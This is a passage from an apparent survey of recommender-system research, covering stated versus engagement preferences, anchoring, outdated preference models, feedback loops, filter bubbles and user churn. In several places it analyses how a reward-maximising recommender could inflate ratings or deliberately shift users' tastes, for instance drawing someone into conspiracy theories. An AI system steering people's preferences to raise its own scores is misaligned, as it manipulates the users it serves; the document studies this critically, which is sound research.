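Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict members' guesses from the machine predictions and from facts about the film and the member. It explained 31% of the variation in guesses by members it had not been trained on. The part of each guess that the model could predict correlated at 0.57 with the later rating, about the same as the trained recommenders in the table, and the rest still correlated at 0.44. Replacing members' guesses with the model's estimates would therefore have gained little over an ordinary recommender.

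Adding summaries of members' earlier guesses about other films to the combined model reduced its error by about 4%. That reduction is indistinguishable from zero, even when the summaries gave more weight to similar films. Adding members' guesses about the film itself then reduced the error by a further 21%. Chen and colleagues conclude that platforms should ask about the items they are about to rank. That would be slow and intrusive in a feed of short videos, but it might suit choosing something that takes up a whole evening.

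Members also said how sure they were of each guess, but this added little because their certainty mostly reflected how strongly they expected to love or hate the film. The surest members were also somewhat too optimistic.

### Ranking Twitter by what people want to see

Milli and colleagues instead asked people whether they wanted to see more of something. They studied Twitter (now X) in February 2023, when its ranking system predicted immediate reactions to each post, such as replying, reposting or lingering for two minutes. Because their comparison keeps the horizon short and changes only the target, it is a good test of stated interest against engagement.

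Researchers recruited 806 Twitter users and collected two sets of posts for each. One set contained the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown the user, and the other contained the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. Users then read all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see posts like each one.

Overall, users valued the posts that Twitter's engagement ranking chose only slightly more than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the answers spread). For political posts, they valued the ranking's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking.

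The posts Twitter chose were also angrier and more partisan than the most recent posts, and they expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or the reader's own side. After reading them, users felt worse about the opposing side and slightly better about their own. Both sets of posts reflected the accounts people had chosen to follow, so the users' choice of accounts alone can't explain the difference.

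Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the roughly twenty posts each user had judged. A post scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and the feed contained the ten highest-scoring posts. It was less angry, less partisan and less politically hostile than Twitter's feed.

Most of that improvement came from showing fewer posts by the reader's political opponents. The new feed had less hostility towards the reader's own group, but about as much towards the opponents as before. Its effect on how users felt about the two sides did not differ significantly from that of Twitter's feed. Milli and colleagues warn that ranking by stated preference could create echo chambers by showing people more of what they already believe.

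Two features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to a real platform. It chose from only about twenty posts, half of which Twitter's engagement ranking had already selected. A platform could search a far larger pool, which might include civil posts from the other side that people would be happy to read. The experiment also ranked posts by the users' actual answers, whereas a platform would usually have to predict those answers and would make mistakes.

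The echo-chamber effect may also be avoidable. Many posts had equal scores, and the experiment broke these ties at random. When Milli and colleagues instead favoured tied posts without political hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and did not increase exposure to the reader's own side. This rule adds a goal chosen by the designer, so the ranking no longer depends only on users' answers.

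In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) used data from September and October 2024 to compare the values that 715 American users said they held, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that a language model identified in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts that X's ranking promoted from those accounts tended slightly against those values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans, and in a second study the promoted posts slightly matched Republicans' values.

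Users' likes and reposts fitted their stated values fairly well, but their replies did not, probably because people often reply to argue. Ranking code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A platform might therefore get closer to what its users value by changing these weights, without running a survey. The evidence for this is thin, since it comes from 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues have not tested whether the replies cause the mismatch.

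### Recommendations that change the answers

The recommender also influences people's stated interests. Many sites display a predicted rating next to each item, and people's own ratings shift towards the number they see, an effect called anchoring. Chen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues that found this effect in consumers' ratings.

A simple model with invented numbers shows how anchoring can distort the labels. Suppose a member would give a film 3 stars without seeing a prediction, but the rating they enter is 80% their own view and 20% the displayed prediction. If the site displays 4.5, the member enters 3.3. A model that learns from this label will display 3.3 to the next member with the same taste, who will enter 3.06. Retraining gradually removes the error here, although the first labels remain in the log. But a system rewarded for high ratings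 would get the most reward by displaying 5 stars for everything, since that would raise this member's rating to 3.4.

Recommendations can also influence what people expect from films they have not seen. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tested this on MovieLens in 2021 with 1,006 members. For each member, they randomly divided the 750 films the site ranked highest into three equal groups. The site recommended films from the first group and asked about them in surveys, asked about films from the second without recommending them, and did neither with the third. The surveys showed a film's title and poster but not its predicted rating, and later asked about some of the same films again.

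On average, a recommendation did not move members' expectations towards the site's prediction. It did so only when members had been unsure, and even for a completely unsure member, the estimates imply a shift of only about a twentieth of a star. Members who opened a film's details page changed their expectations by about a fifth of a star, but they had chosen to look, so the page may not have caused the whole change. The experiment could also have missed the largest shifts, because it measured expectations only for films that members had not yet watched. *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2024), a later version of the paper, reports that recommendations influence consumption through people's beliefs, particularly among less experienced consumers.

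In this experiment, recommendations had a clearer effect on what people watched than on their stated expectations. Members watched 1.2% of the films that the site neither asked about nor recommended. Asking about a film raised this by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised it by a further 1.8.

If the site's prediction is based on the ratings of people with similar taste, an unsure member who takes it into account may be better informed, so a shift towards it is not necessarily a distortion. Chen and colleagues found little sign that members just copied the prediction. Members' guesses equalled it, rounded to the nearest half star, 14.9% of the time, compared with 13.1% when each guess was paired with the prediction for another film.

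### Users who know what counts

People may also change what they tell a recommender to get better recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a music player they had built. The analysis covers 657 participants, who each listened to songs in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, the researchers told one group that the system would pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and another that it would pay more attention to how long they listened. A third group received no such information. The player chose songs at random for everyone, so the groups differed only in what they believed about it.

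Participants who believed that likes mattered used the like and dislike buttons on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for those who believed that listening time mattered. The ratio is about 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives it as 1.9. The group given no information fell in between, which suggests that people already assume music services take likes into account.

Cen and colleagues also promised half of the participants personal recommendations at the end. On average, these participants liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others, and they skipped more songs within the first five seconds. They apparently gave up some listening pleasure to teach the system their taste.

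Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the description of the system mattered most to participants who expected recommendations. It should have if people used the buttons more only to improve their recommendations. Some participants may just have done what the instructions seemed to ask for, but that can't be the whole explanation, because participants who expected recommendations also clicked more on other controls, such as pause and rewind, which the instructions never mentioned.

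In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adjust their behaviour on real platforms. Some use a private browsing window or keep separate accounts for different moods, and some ignore things they like because they don't want to see too many similar ones.

When people behave this way, a like is partly an instruction to the system, similar to an answer to "Do you want to see more of this?" This can help a recommender, since these users are trying to tell it what they want, but it also makes the labels depend on what people believe about the system. If a platform announced that it would rank by survey answers, people might answer the same survey differently, and a model fitted to the old answers would interpret the new ones incorrectly. The problem already affects clicks and listening time. When someone skips a favourite song to avoid hearing ten more like it, the system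 logs the skip as a sign that they did not want to hear that song.

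## Preference models that go out of date

Even an accurate record of what someone wants becomes less accurate as that person changes. Kasirzadeh and Evans raise this as an objection to the frozen preference model, which scores recommendations by what a user liked when it was fitted. They imagine a user who becomes interested in politics without any prompting and clicks more often on the few political articles that appear. A recommender that relied on the old model would serve this user poorly because it would keep showing very few of them.

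The frozen model goes out of date for the same reason that it protects against steering, which is that its scores stay the same whatever happens to the user. Because the score of a political article is fixed, the recommender can't gain by creating an interest in politics, but it also can't respond to one that arises for other reasons. To follow such a change, the score has to depend on the user's current preferences, including any changes the recommender has caused in them.

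### A new interest over twelve months

Suppose an app recommends one item a month. In month 0, it records that a user clicks on comedy with probability 0.5 and on politics with probability 0.2. The user's interest in comedy stays the same, while their interest in politics rises by 0.05 a month without any recommendation. The two probabilities are equal in month 6, and politics is the better choice from month 7.

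| Month | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Best choice (politics)** | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 4.05 |
| **Frozen model** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| **Model refreshed every three months** | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 3.90 |

The frozen model keeps recommending comedy and loses 1.05 expected clicks. The app refreshes the other model in months 3, 6, 9 and 12, just before the recommendation. In month 6 the two interests are tied and the model stays with comedy, so it loses 0.15 expected clicks before it switches in month 9. This assumes that each refresh measures both interests correctly, which the app could not do from a log of comedy items alone.

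Suppose that some of the comedy items were political satire, and that they caused 0.03 of the monthly rise in the user's interest in politics. Without them, that interest would have reached only 0.44 by month 12, and the user would still prefer comedy. But the refreshed model records 0.65 in month 9 and switches to politics. The user sees the same items and gives the same responses whether or not the satire had this effect, so nobody can tell from the log whether it caused any of the rise. The app could withhold satire from a random group of users and compare them with the rest, but this would estimate the average effect, not the effect on any one person.

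With a one-step recommender, this influence enters the model by accident. A recommender that planned a year ahead, and expected each refreshed model to score its later choices, could earn a higher total score by picking satire early on. Counting only the scores up to the next refresh would remove this incentive, because the model stays fixed until then, but it would also limit the recommender to planning at most three months ahead.

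Retraining the preference model may also fail to undo an earlier influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would if he came to believe them. If the company fits the model after Bob has come to believe them, a recommender that maximises the model's scores will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and will draw him back in if he loses interest. If the company then retrains the model, Bob may just repeat that he wants more.

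### The user, the catalogue and the context

A recommender can also go out of date when nobody's tastes have changed. *Decomposing Staleness in Recommender Systems* (Bai, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways this happens on Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos from the web. A new item can make an old one obsolete, as when news that a baseball player has signed with a team replaces reports about his options. Other items, such as a guide to tonight's meteor shower, lose their value with time.

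Google uses a separate filter for each problem. One compares pairs of items to judge whether the newer makes the older obsolete. The other predicts from an item's content how much of its lifetime traffic it has already received. Over two years, users' complaints about stale items fell by 54.9% from their level before the filters. Other changes to the feed may have contributed, but randomised tests also found that the filters reduced stale content. Neither filter uses information about the reader, so Google can reduce this kind of staleness without updating its models of users' preferences.

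Context changes even faster. Zou and Sun describe shoppers who switch product categories within seconds, while prices, stock and delivery times also change. A model that takes the current price or the time of day as an input can adjust to these changes without refitting.

Changes in the user are usually slower. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that adolescents give more weight to novelty and peer approval, and that older people care more about emotionally meaningful relationships. A recommender needs new information about the user to follow these changes, but its own recommendations may have influenced that information. It can also be hard to tell whether the user has changed. Someone who watches football every night for a month may have become a fan or may just be following a tournament.

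### How quickly accuracy falls

Studies on production data find that models lose accuracy quickly, but mostly measure the effects of these kinds of change together. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on data from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen click above a randomly chosen non-click. Over an hour, a model without updates scored 1.29% lower on average than one updated every ten minutes. Few people's lasting tastes change within an hour, so most of this loss probably came from new items, passing trends and changes in context.

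Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026), in *X-split Argus*, measured the effect over several days in a system that predicts clicks on advertisements. They kept the model's parameters fixed but gave it up-to-date records of each user's actions. Its advantage over the production system, measured by prediction error, still shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. For comparison, the model's error in the main test was 0.81% lower than its predecessor's. Up-to-date user records therefore don't fully make up for outdated parameters.

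*Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (2026) describes an advertising model at Yandex, a Russian internet company, that combines a stored summary of each user's long-term history with their latest actions. The study measures the effects of old summaries and an old model separately. Using summaries that were five days old reduced the model's accuracy gain by 0.38 points, while using a model that was six months old reduced it by 3.40 points. The deployed design gained 11.7 points in the main comparison.

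The paper concludes that regular retraining matters much more than frequent updates to the summaries, but it compares summaries that were five days old with a model that was six months old. Performance fell by about 0.08 points for each day the summaries aged and about 0.02 for each day the model aged. Up-to-date data on recent actions probably also made up for part of what the old summaries missed.

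The list of available items can age too. In tests on data from Foursquare, a service for finding places to visit, *SCaLRec* (2026) found that accuracy fell steadily as the stored information about users aged, and fell faster when the list of candidate places was equally old.

These results concern advertisements, clicks and visits to places, so they don't show how fast a model of stated interests would go out of date. Film tastes seem to change slowly, since MovieLens members' guesses agreed fairly well with ratings they had given about four years earlier.

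### Ways of keeping up

The simplest method is to give recent data more weight. In the politics example, suppose the app can observe the click rate for politics every month. By month 9, the unweighted average of months 0 to 8 is 0.40, so the app would still recommend comedy. If each month counts twice as much as the one before, the average is 0.55 and the app switches to politics. However, this weighted average is about as noisy as an unweighted average of three months, so a few chance clicks can look like a new interest.

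A sequence model is another option. It reads a user's past actions in order and can respond to new ones without being refitted. Ploshkin and colleagues' system reads up to 8,192 past events per user, which a daily job compresses into a short summary. Serving the model takes 15% more processors than serving its predecessor. But using the history as an input means that a recommender that plans ahead can gain by changing its users.

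Companies also retrain the model itself. Ploshkin and colleagues update theirs every day on the latest three days of clicks, which still leaves it one to two days behind. Retraining a large model from scratch every day would be too expensive at Netflix, according to *GenPage* (2026). Netflix instead updates the model daily on the newest data and a sample of older data, so that the model keeps what it has learned. Netflix repeats the full training on a longer span of history less often.

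Faster updates are harder to deliver. Yu and colleagues report that more than a tenth of the stored values describing users and items in a ByteDance system changed within ten minutes. Copying a tenth of a 200-terabyte model to the machines that serve users would take over 26 minutes on a fast network. They instead train small corrections on the serving machines.

New data can also make a model worse. *Trinity* (2026), which deals with users new to a service, warns that their behaviour changes so much that a day's data may mislead the model. Its system replaces the old model only if the new one ranks items better and predicts a number of clicks close to the actual number.

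A more ambitious approach is to model how recommendations change people and work backwards to their original tastes. Dean and Morgenstern do this with a measure of affinity between user and item that runs from −1 to 1. In their model, showing people something they like makes them like it more, and showing them something they dislike makes them dislike it more. If $a_0$ is a user's original affinity for an item and $a_t$ the affinity after $t$ showings of it, then

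$$\frac{1}{a_t^2} - 1 = \frac{1}{(1+\eta)^{2t}}\left(\frac{1}{a_0^2} - 1\right)$$

where $\eta$ is the strength of the effect of one showing, taken here as constant. With $\eta = 0.1$, ten showings raise an affinity of 0.5 to 0.83. Someone who knew $\eta$ could reverse the calculation and recover the original 0.5, but someone who assumed half the true value would get 0.68. The model also contains no cause of change other than recommendations, so it would misread an interest in politics that the user had developed independently.

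Platforms can instead ask people again, but this takes up users' time, and the MovieLens study found that their earlier answers about other items are a poor substitute for a current answer. The wording of a question can also influence the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite the finding that people judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than its death rate. They conclude that asking people about their preferences affects how they form them.

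Instagram lets its users do some of the updating. It lists topics based on each person's activity and lets them add or remove topics. According to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, the company began testing the list for short videos in October 2025 and added its Explore feed in April 2026. The list was extended to the main feed in June 2026, but Bell (2026) notes in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now* that people still can't use it to ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Social Media Today's *Instagram tests more algorithm controls* reports that Instagram is also testing ways to refine recommendations through conversation.

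An editable list lets people reject an interest without knowing where it came from. If the satire in the example had drawn someone into politics and they regretted it, they could delete the topic. But the list goes out of date if nobody maintains it, and Social Media Today expects that most people won't use it, though it gives no usage figures. The suggested topics also come from past behaviour, so people who accept them without much thought may confirm interests that the feed encouraged.

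### Which changes people would want followed

Even if a platform knew the cause of every change, it would still have to decide which changes to follow. Ashton and Franklin argue that it can't decide from causes alone, because people welcome some of the changes that recommendations cause. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually introduced him to mushroom dishes would change his tastes in a way he wants, so it would serve him better than one that kept them as they were.

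People also have preferences about how their preferences change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) call these preference-change preferences in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, and distinguish permissible change from manipulation. Someone might be happy to become interested in politics by reading about an election, but object to a feed that produced the same interest by making them angry. A model of current interests would record the same interest in both cases.

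Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. The recommender would have to predict the change, which the satire example shows is difficult. They also suggest telling users what the system has learned about them. If it infers from someone's behaviour that they like 1970s musicals, they could confirm this or say the behaviour was an anomaly. A platform could use the same step to check whether a user wants recommendations based on a new interest.

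The answer may still depend on when the platform asks. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food anyway. Refusing would override what she wants now, but ordering the food would break the commitment she asked the assistant to help her keep. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count. Each rule either can reward unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often allows only doing nothing.

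Kanwal and Tran propose a test called reflective endorsement, under which a system's influence is acceptable only if the person, looking back, would not seriously regret the whole course of events. The test would allow the mushrooms. By itself, it would also allow a system to win approval by changing the person who later gives it, as with Bob, who ends up wanting conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran therefore combine it with limits on how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs. Ashton and Franklin acknowledge a similar weakness in their own proposal, since a recommender could try to change people's preferences about their preferences and then get their consent to the other changes.

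## Feedback loops and filter bubbles

Retraining keeps a model up to date, but the new data cover only the items the previous version showed and the people who were still there to respond. This feedback loop can narrow what people see and change what they like, even when the training objective rewards neither effect. People often call the narrowing caused by personalisation a filter bubble, after the title of Eli Pariser's 2011 book.

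Three mechanisms can drive the feedback loop. A platform gets no labels for items it never shows. Showing an item can make people like it more. And people who get poor recommendations may leave, so the data increasingly describe those who stay.

### Items that never get another chance

Suppose an app offers comedy and cooking videos, and a new user clicks on comedy with probability 0.5 and on cooking with probability 0.6. By chance the user skips the first three cooking videos, as about 6% of such users would. The app estimates click rates cautiously by adding one imaginary click and one imaginary skip to each record, so its estimate for cooking is 0.2. Its estimate for comedy settles near 0.5. A one-step recommender then shows only comedy. It gets no further responses to cooking, so the estimate stays at 0.2 however often the platform retrains the model.

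The app eventually corrects the opposite mistake. If a user who dislikes cooking happened to click on the first three cooking videos, the app would show more of them, the user would skip most of those, and the estimate would fall. Underestimates of an item's appeal therefore last longer than overestimates. The first user averages 0.1 fewer clicks per video, but this loss isn't visible in the log because the model accurately predicts the responses to comedy.

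Routine testing can miss the problem too. Engineers usually test a model on responses held out of its training data, but an earlier recommender also selected the items in those responses. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) points out that such tests favour models that resemble the earlier recommender.

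### How popular items gain

Large recommenders also learn from other people with similar records, so three skips alone rarely determine what someone is shown. But this helps most with items that many people have already tried. In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) simulated a feedback loop using about a million film ratings by 6,040 members of MovieLens. In each of 20 rounds, they trained a recommender on the members' records, produced a list of films for every member and added films from that list to the member's record.

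One study tested three film recommenders over repeated rounds. The first gave everybody the most popular films they had not yet seen, the second relied on the 50 members with the most similar ratings, and the third represented each member and film as a list of numbers. With all three, the average popularity of the recommended films rose over the rounds, and the share of the catalogue recommended to anyone shrank.

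If the recommended films are 20% more popular than the average film in the log, and responses to them make up a tenth of the enlarged log, the average popularity in the log rises by 2%. The next model is then trained on the enlarged log. The average keeps rising as long as each model recommends films that are more popular than the average in its own training data.

The loop affected women more than men. Women were 28% of the members and had given a quarter of the ratings. The genre mix in their records moved towards that of the whole membership, which mostly reflected men's ratings. It ended further from where it started than the men's mix did.

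However, the simulated members chose films by their position on the list, regardless of their own tastes, so their records were bound to drift towards whatever the recommender listed. Real people would have ignored some of those films. Mansoury and colleagues note that their results describe changes in recorded preferences, not in what people like. The distinction matters less for training the next model, which learns only from recorded preferences.

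Chaney and colleagues gave their simulated users more choice. Each of the 100 users had fixed tastes and chose items based on both their personal appeal and their position, so an item in tenth place needed about six times the appeal of the top item to be chosen instead. The researchers measured how many items pairs of similar users had in common. They compared this with the overlap under an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes, because people with the same tastes should often choose the same things.

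In the simulation, training each recommender only once briefly made users' choices slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, and then the difference faded. Retraining after every round kept making their choices more alike, with no matching gain in enjoyment. The users who got the least enjoyment relative to the ideal were generally those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Users' tastes never changed, so retraining on selected data was enough to make their choices more alike.

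### Coming to like what one sees

If people do change, a one-step recommender can shift their preferences a lot by accident. Suppose a user clicks on a hobby topic with probability 0.5 at every showing. A second topic has a click probability that starts at 0.55 and rises by 0.1 with each showing, up to a maximum of 0.9. The recommender picks the second topic because 0.55 is higher than 0.5. The click probability reaches 0.9 by the fifth showing, and ten showings bring 8.2 expected clicks.

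The recommender would have shown the same ten items if the user's interest in the topic had stayed at 0.55, so it isn't exploiting the change in Kasirzadeh and Evans's sense. The outcome depends on which topic is ahead at the start. A user whose interest in the new topic begins at 0.52 ends at 0.9, while a user whose interest begins at 0.48 is never shown the topic and stays there.

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa et al., 2019) compares how fast different recommenders cause such drift. The simulated user has an interest score for each of 100 items, and a score of 0 means a 50% chance of a click. The system shows five items at each of 5,000 time steps. Each item has its own step size, drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. A click adds the step size to the user's interest in that item, and a skip subtracts it. If the step size is positive, clicks therefore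 increase interest, which leads to more clicks. The table lists the recommenders from fastest to slowest drift.

| Recommender | How it picks five items |
|---|---|
| **Long-run maximiser** | Knows every step size and shows the items for which clicks raise interest fastest |
| **Perfect one-step recommender** | Knows the user's current interests exactly and shows the highest |
| **Thompson sampling** | A bandit that draws a plausible click rate for each item and shows the highest |
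| **Upper confidence bound** | A bandit that gives a bonus to items it has rarely shown |
| **Random** | Ignores the user's interests |

Every recommender except the random one soon concentrated on about five items, which also became the user's strongest interests. The one-step recommender caused this drift without being rewarded for it, and its perfect accuracy made the drift worse because it kept returning to items the user already liked. But the long-run maximiser caused the drift much faster than the others.

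Jiang and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, if a user's interest in an item grows when it is high and shrinks when it is low, repeatedly showing the item will eventually move that interest arbitrarily far from where it began. The choice of recommender affects only how fast this happens. The result depends on interests having no upper limit and on people not tiring of their favourites, so the ranking of recommenders by speed is more informative than the long-run outcome.

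In Dean and Morgenstern's model, too, people grow fonder of things they like, so a poor recommendation can turn out well. If a recommender keeps showing a user any item they lean towards even slightly, their taste shifts until it matches the item. A recommender that starts with a mediocre guess will therefore get excellent responses later, and nobody could tell from those responses that the user had adapted to the guess. People who start with different tastes but are shown the same item also end up with the same taste. Dean and Morgenstern call this mode collapse. They distinguish it from polarisation because it removes variety among similar people without necessarily driving the whole population towards two poles.

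People might notice the drift and resist it. *Reactive Users vs. Recommendation Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a user whose opinion lies between −1 and 1. After a click, the opinion becomes a weighted average of the user's original opinion, their latest opinion and the recommended item. After a skip, it moves back towards the original. In one example, the user starts at −1, the platform always recommends content at 1, and the user clicks 90% of the time. By the paper's formula, the opinion settles at about −0.08 on average, almost halfway to the content.

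A second user divides their chance of clicking by 1.2 whenever their opinion is at least 0.3 away from the original. This user's opinion returns to −1, but their chance of clicking falls to zero. It falls that far partly because Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's model never raises the chance of clicking again after the opinion recovers. When the simulated platform tried new recommendations every five steps and kept the best, it found content closer to the user's views, and the user reduced their clicking less.

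### Learning from those who stay

A recommender can look better than it is when dissatisfied users leave. Suppose half of an app's users click on 90% of what they see and the other half on 30%, for an average of 60%. If the second half leaves, the average rises to 90%, although nobody has received a better recommendation. Training the next model on the remaining users' clicks then doesn't reward it for learning what the users who left wanted.

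*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can happen to a group that starts out equal in size and equally well served. In the paper's simplest example, a model chooses one number for all users. One group wants −1 and the other wants 1, and the loss is the squared distance between the model's number and the number the user wants. The share of users who stay for the next round is $e^{-\text{loss}}$, and the same number of newcomers joins each group.

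If the groups are equal, the best choice is 0, and each group keeps 37% of its users. But if one group is slightly larger by chance, the best choice moves towards what that group wants, so the group keeps more users and grows further. While the groups are nearly equal, the imbalance grows by about 10% a round. Eventually the choice matches what one group wants, and that group keeps all its members while the other keeps fewer than 2%. In a second example, where a model sorts people into two categories, both groups start with 1,000 users, and after 500 rounds almost none of the data comes from one of them.

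A real recommender can choose differently for each user, so it can serve both groups if it can tell them apart. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender that guesses from a user's features whether the user prefers popular or niche items. A right guess makes users of that type more likely to return, and a wrong guess makes them less likely to. If the typical features of the two types point in opposite directions, both types stay. If the features overlap, niche users disappear once the share of popular-item users passes a threshold. With one set of features the threshold was 35%, so niche users left even when they made up half the population, but stayed when they made up three quarters of it.

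The threshold can also move as people join and leave. In one simulation with equal shares, both types of user became more active at first, but the threshold then fell from 53% to 49%, and the niche users left.

Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. Close to half of the listeners who mainly chose niche items went 30 days without activity, compared with a quarter of those who mainly chose popular ones. This fits the model, but the logs are not enough to establish that poor recommendations drove people away, because niche listeners might also leave if the service lacks the music they want.

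Users who leave one platform may be served well by another. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022) considers a social network whose recommendations do not appeal to younger people. If a rival predicts their tastes better, they spend more time there, and the rival gets more data about them and improves. The first network's predictions for young users may get worse, which gives them another reason to leave.

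### What exploration and correction cost

In the cooking example, exploration would fix the problem with few lost clicks. Suppose the app gives one slot in twenty to a cooking video, whatever its estimate. For the user who likes cooking, the estimate would typically pass 0.5 after about 15 more cooking videos, or 300 videos in all, and the recommender would switch. For a user who really does click on only 20% of cooking videos, the same rule would reduce clicks by 0.015 per video, or 3% of the total.

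Engagement falls as recommendations become more random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) estimates the loss using a model of viewing choices fitted to data from two million Netflix users. Replacing all recommendations with random ones would reduce engagement by 16% and barely make viewing more diverse. Returning to matrix factorisation, an older personalised method, would reduce engagement by 4%, and recommending only popular titles would reduce it by 12%. Both would also make viewing less diverse. These are model predictions, although the model's estimates of how viewers switch between titles agreed well with a separate randomised experiment.

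Exploration can also drive people away, because it means showing them things they may dislike. *Churn-Aware Recommendation Planning under Aggregated Preference Feedback* (2025) describes this risk for services that cannot identify their users and so have to explore more in every session. Recommending an unfamiliar genre may reveal a lot about somebody's taste, but it may also lead them to close the app.

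Exploration does not reliably prevent drift either when showing an item raises interest in it. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of random noise to the scores of their perfect one-step recommender, the drift sped up, because the noise helped the recommender find items for which interest grew quickly, and it then kept showing them. Larger amounts slowed the drift again. The most effective combination in their simulation was continued exploration with a steady supply of new items, which limits how often any one item appears. With the perfect one-step recommender and the long-run maximiser, new items slowed the drift but did not stop it.

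Dean and Morgenstern propose a more targeted kind of randomness. In their model, a taste and an item are both directions, and the user's affinity for the item is the cosine of the angle between them. Suppose two items lie 30 degrees to either side of a user's taste, giving each an affinity of 0.87. Always showing one of them pulls the taste towards it until the affinity reaches 1. Showing each half the time makes the pulls cancel out on average, so the taste stays roughly where it was and the affinity stays near 0.87. Keeping the taste stable therefore leaves the affinity about 13% below what the platform could have reached. The method works only if the platform knows the original taste and has suitable items around it, and if users become less easily influenced over time.

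Another approach corrects the data instead of the recommendations. If the platform records how likely it was to show each item, it can weight every response by the inverse of that probability. A response to an item with a 5% chance of appearing then counts twenty times, to make up for responses the platform did not collect. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting could make simulated users less alike and serve them better. *The Dynamics of Recommender Systems* (Krauth, 2022) develops a related correction for feedback loops.

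Weighting cannot help with items that had no chance of appearing, so it requires some exploration. It also makes estimates noisier, because one chance click can count as twenty. It corrects only for which items people saw, so if earlier recommendations have changed somebody's tastes, even a perfectly weighted model will predict the changed tastes.

To protect users at risk of leaving, Hashimoto and colleagues minimize a worst-case loss instead of the average loss. Their method gives extra weight to the examples that the model predicts badly, which limits the loss of any group above a chosen minimum size, even if nobody knows who belongs to it. In a test of text autocompletion with paid online workers, it made minority users more satisfied. However, it tends to raise the average loss, which ordinary training already minimizes. It also gives extra weight to people who are just unpredictable.

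### Whether reinforcement learners escape the loop

Reinforcement learning also has the problem of missing labels. A policy trained on old logs has little information about items that rarely appear in them, and a policy trained on a simulated user inherits the gaps in the data used to build the simulation.

Planning ahead gives a recommender a reason to fill those gaps, because what it learns about a user now can improve many later choices. A one-step recommender ignores this benefit, so it explores only if engineers build exploration in. *Modeling Churn in Recommender Systems with Aggregated Preferences* proves that when users may leave, the best policy explores first and settles on what to recommend after a finite number of steps. Planning also accounts for the reward lost when a user leaves, but this doesn't guarantee good service for everyone. In the example from that paper described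 earlier, the optimal policy kept half the users for a long time and lost the other half almost at once.

When showing an item raises interest in it, planning makes the drift worse. A one-step recommender would reinforce the topic starting at 0.55 but not the outrage topic starting at 0.4, while a reinforcement learner with a long enough horizon could gain from reinforcing either. This is why the long-run maximiser in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues drifted fastest, although, unlike any real learner, it had each interest's growth rate from the start.

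### Variety on real platforms

A simulation can show that a feedback loop is possible, but not how strong it is on a real platform. Narrowing for one user is also easily confused with similarity across users. A service that recommends the same fifty hits to everybody may give each person a varied list while making users more alike, whereas one that gives each person a single niche narrows what each person sees but keeps users different from one another.

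In 2020, David Holtz and colleagues reported a randomised experiment on Spotify in which personalised podcast recommendations increased listening. Each listener's podcasts became about 12% less diverse, but listening across all users became about 6% more diverse, because people moved into narrower interests that differed from one another's.

Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, report a larger and more recent experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. For 60 days in early 2025, one group kept the recommender as it stood at the start, and the other received every improvement Netflix made. The researchers, all of whom worked for Netflix, measured concentration as the chance that two randomly chosen plays are of the same title. The improvements lowered this measure by 1.2% for plays and 5.7% for recommendations.

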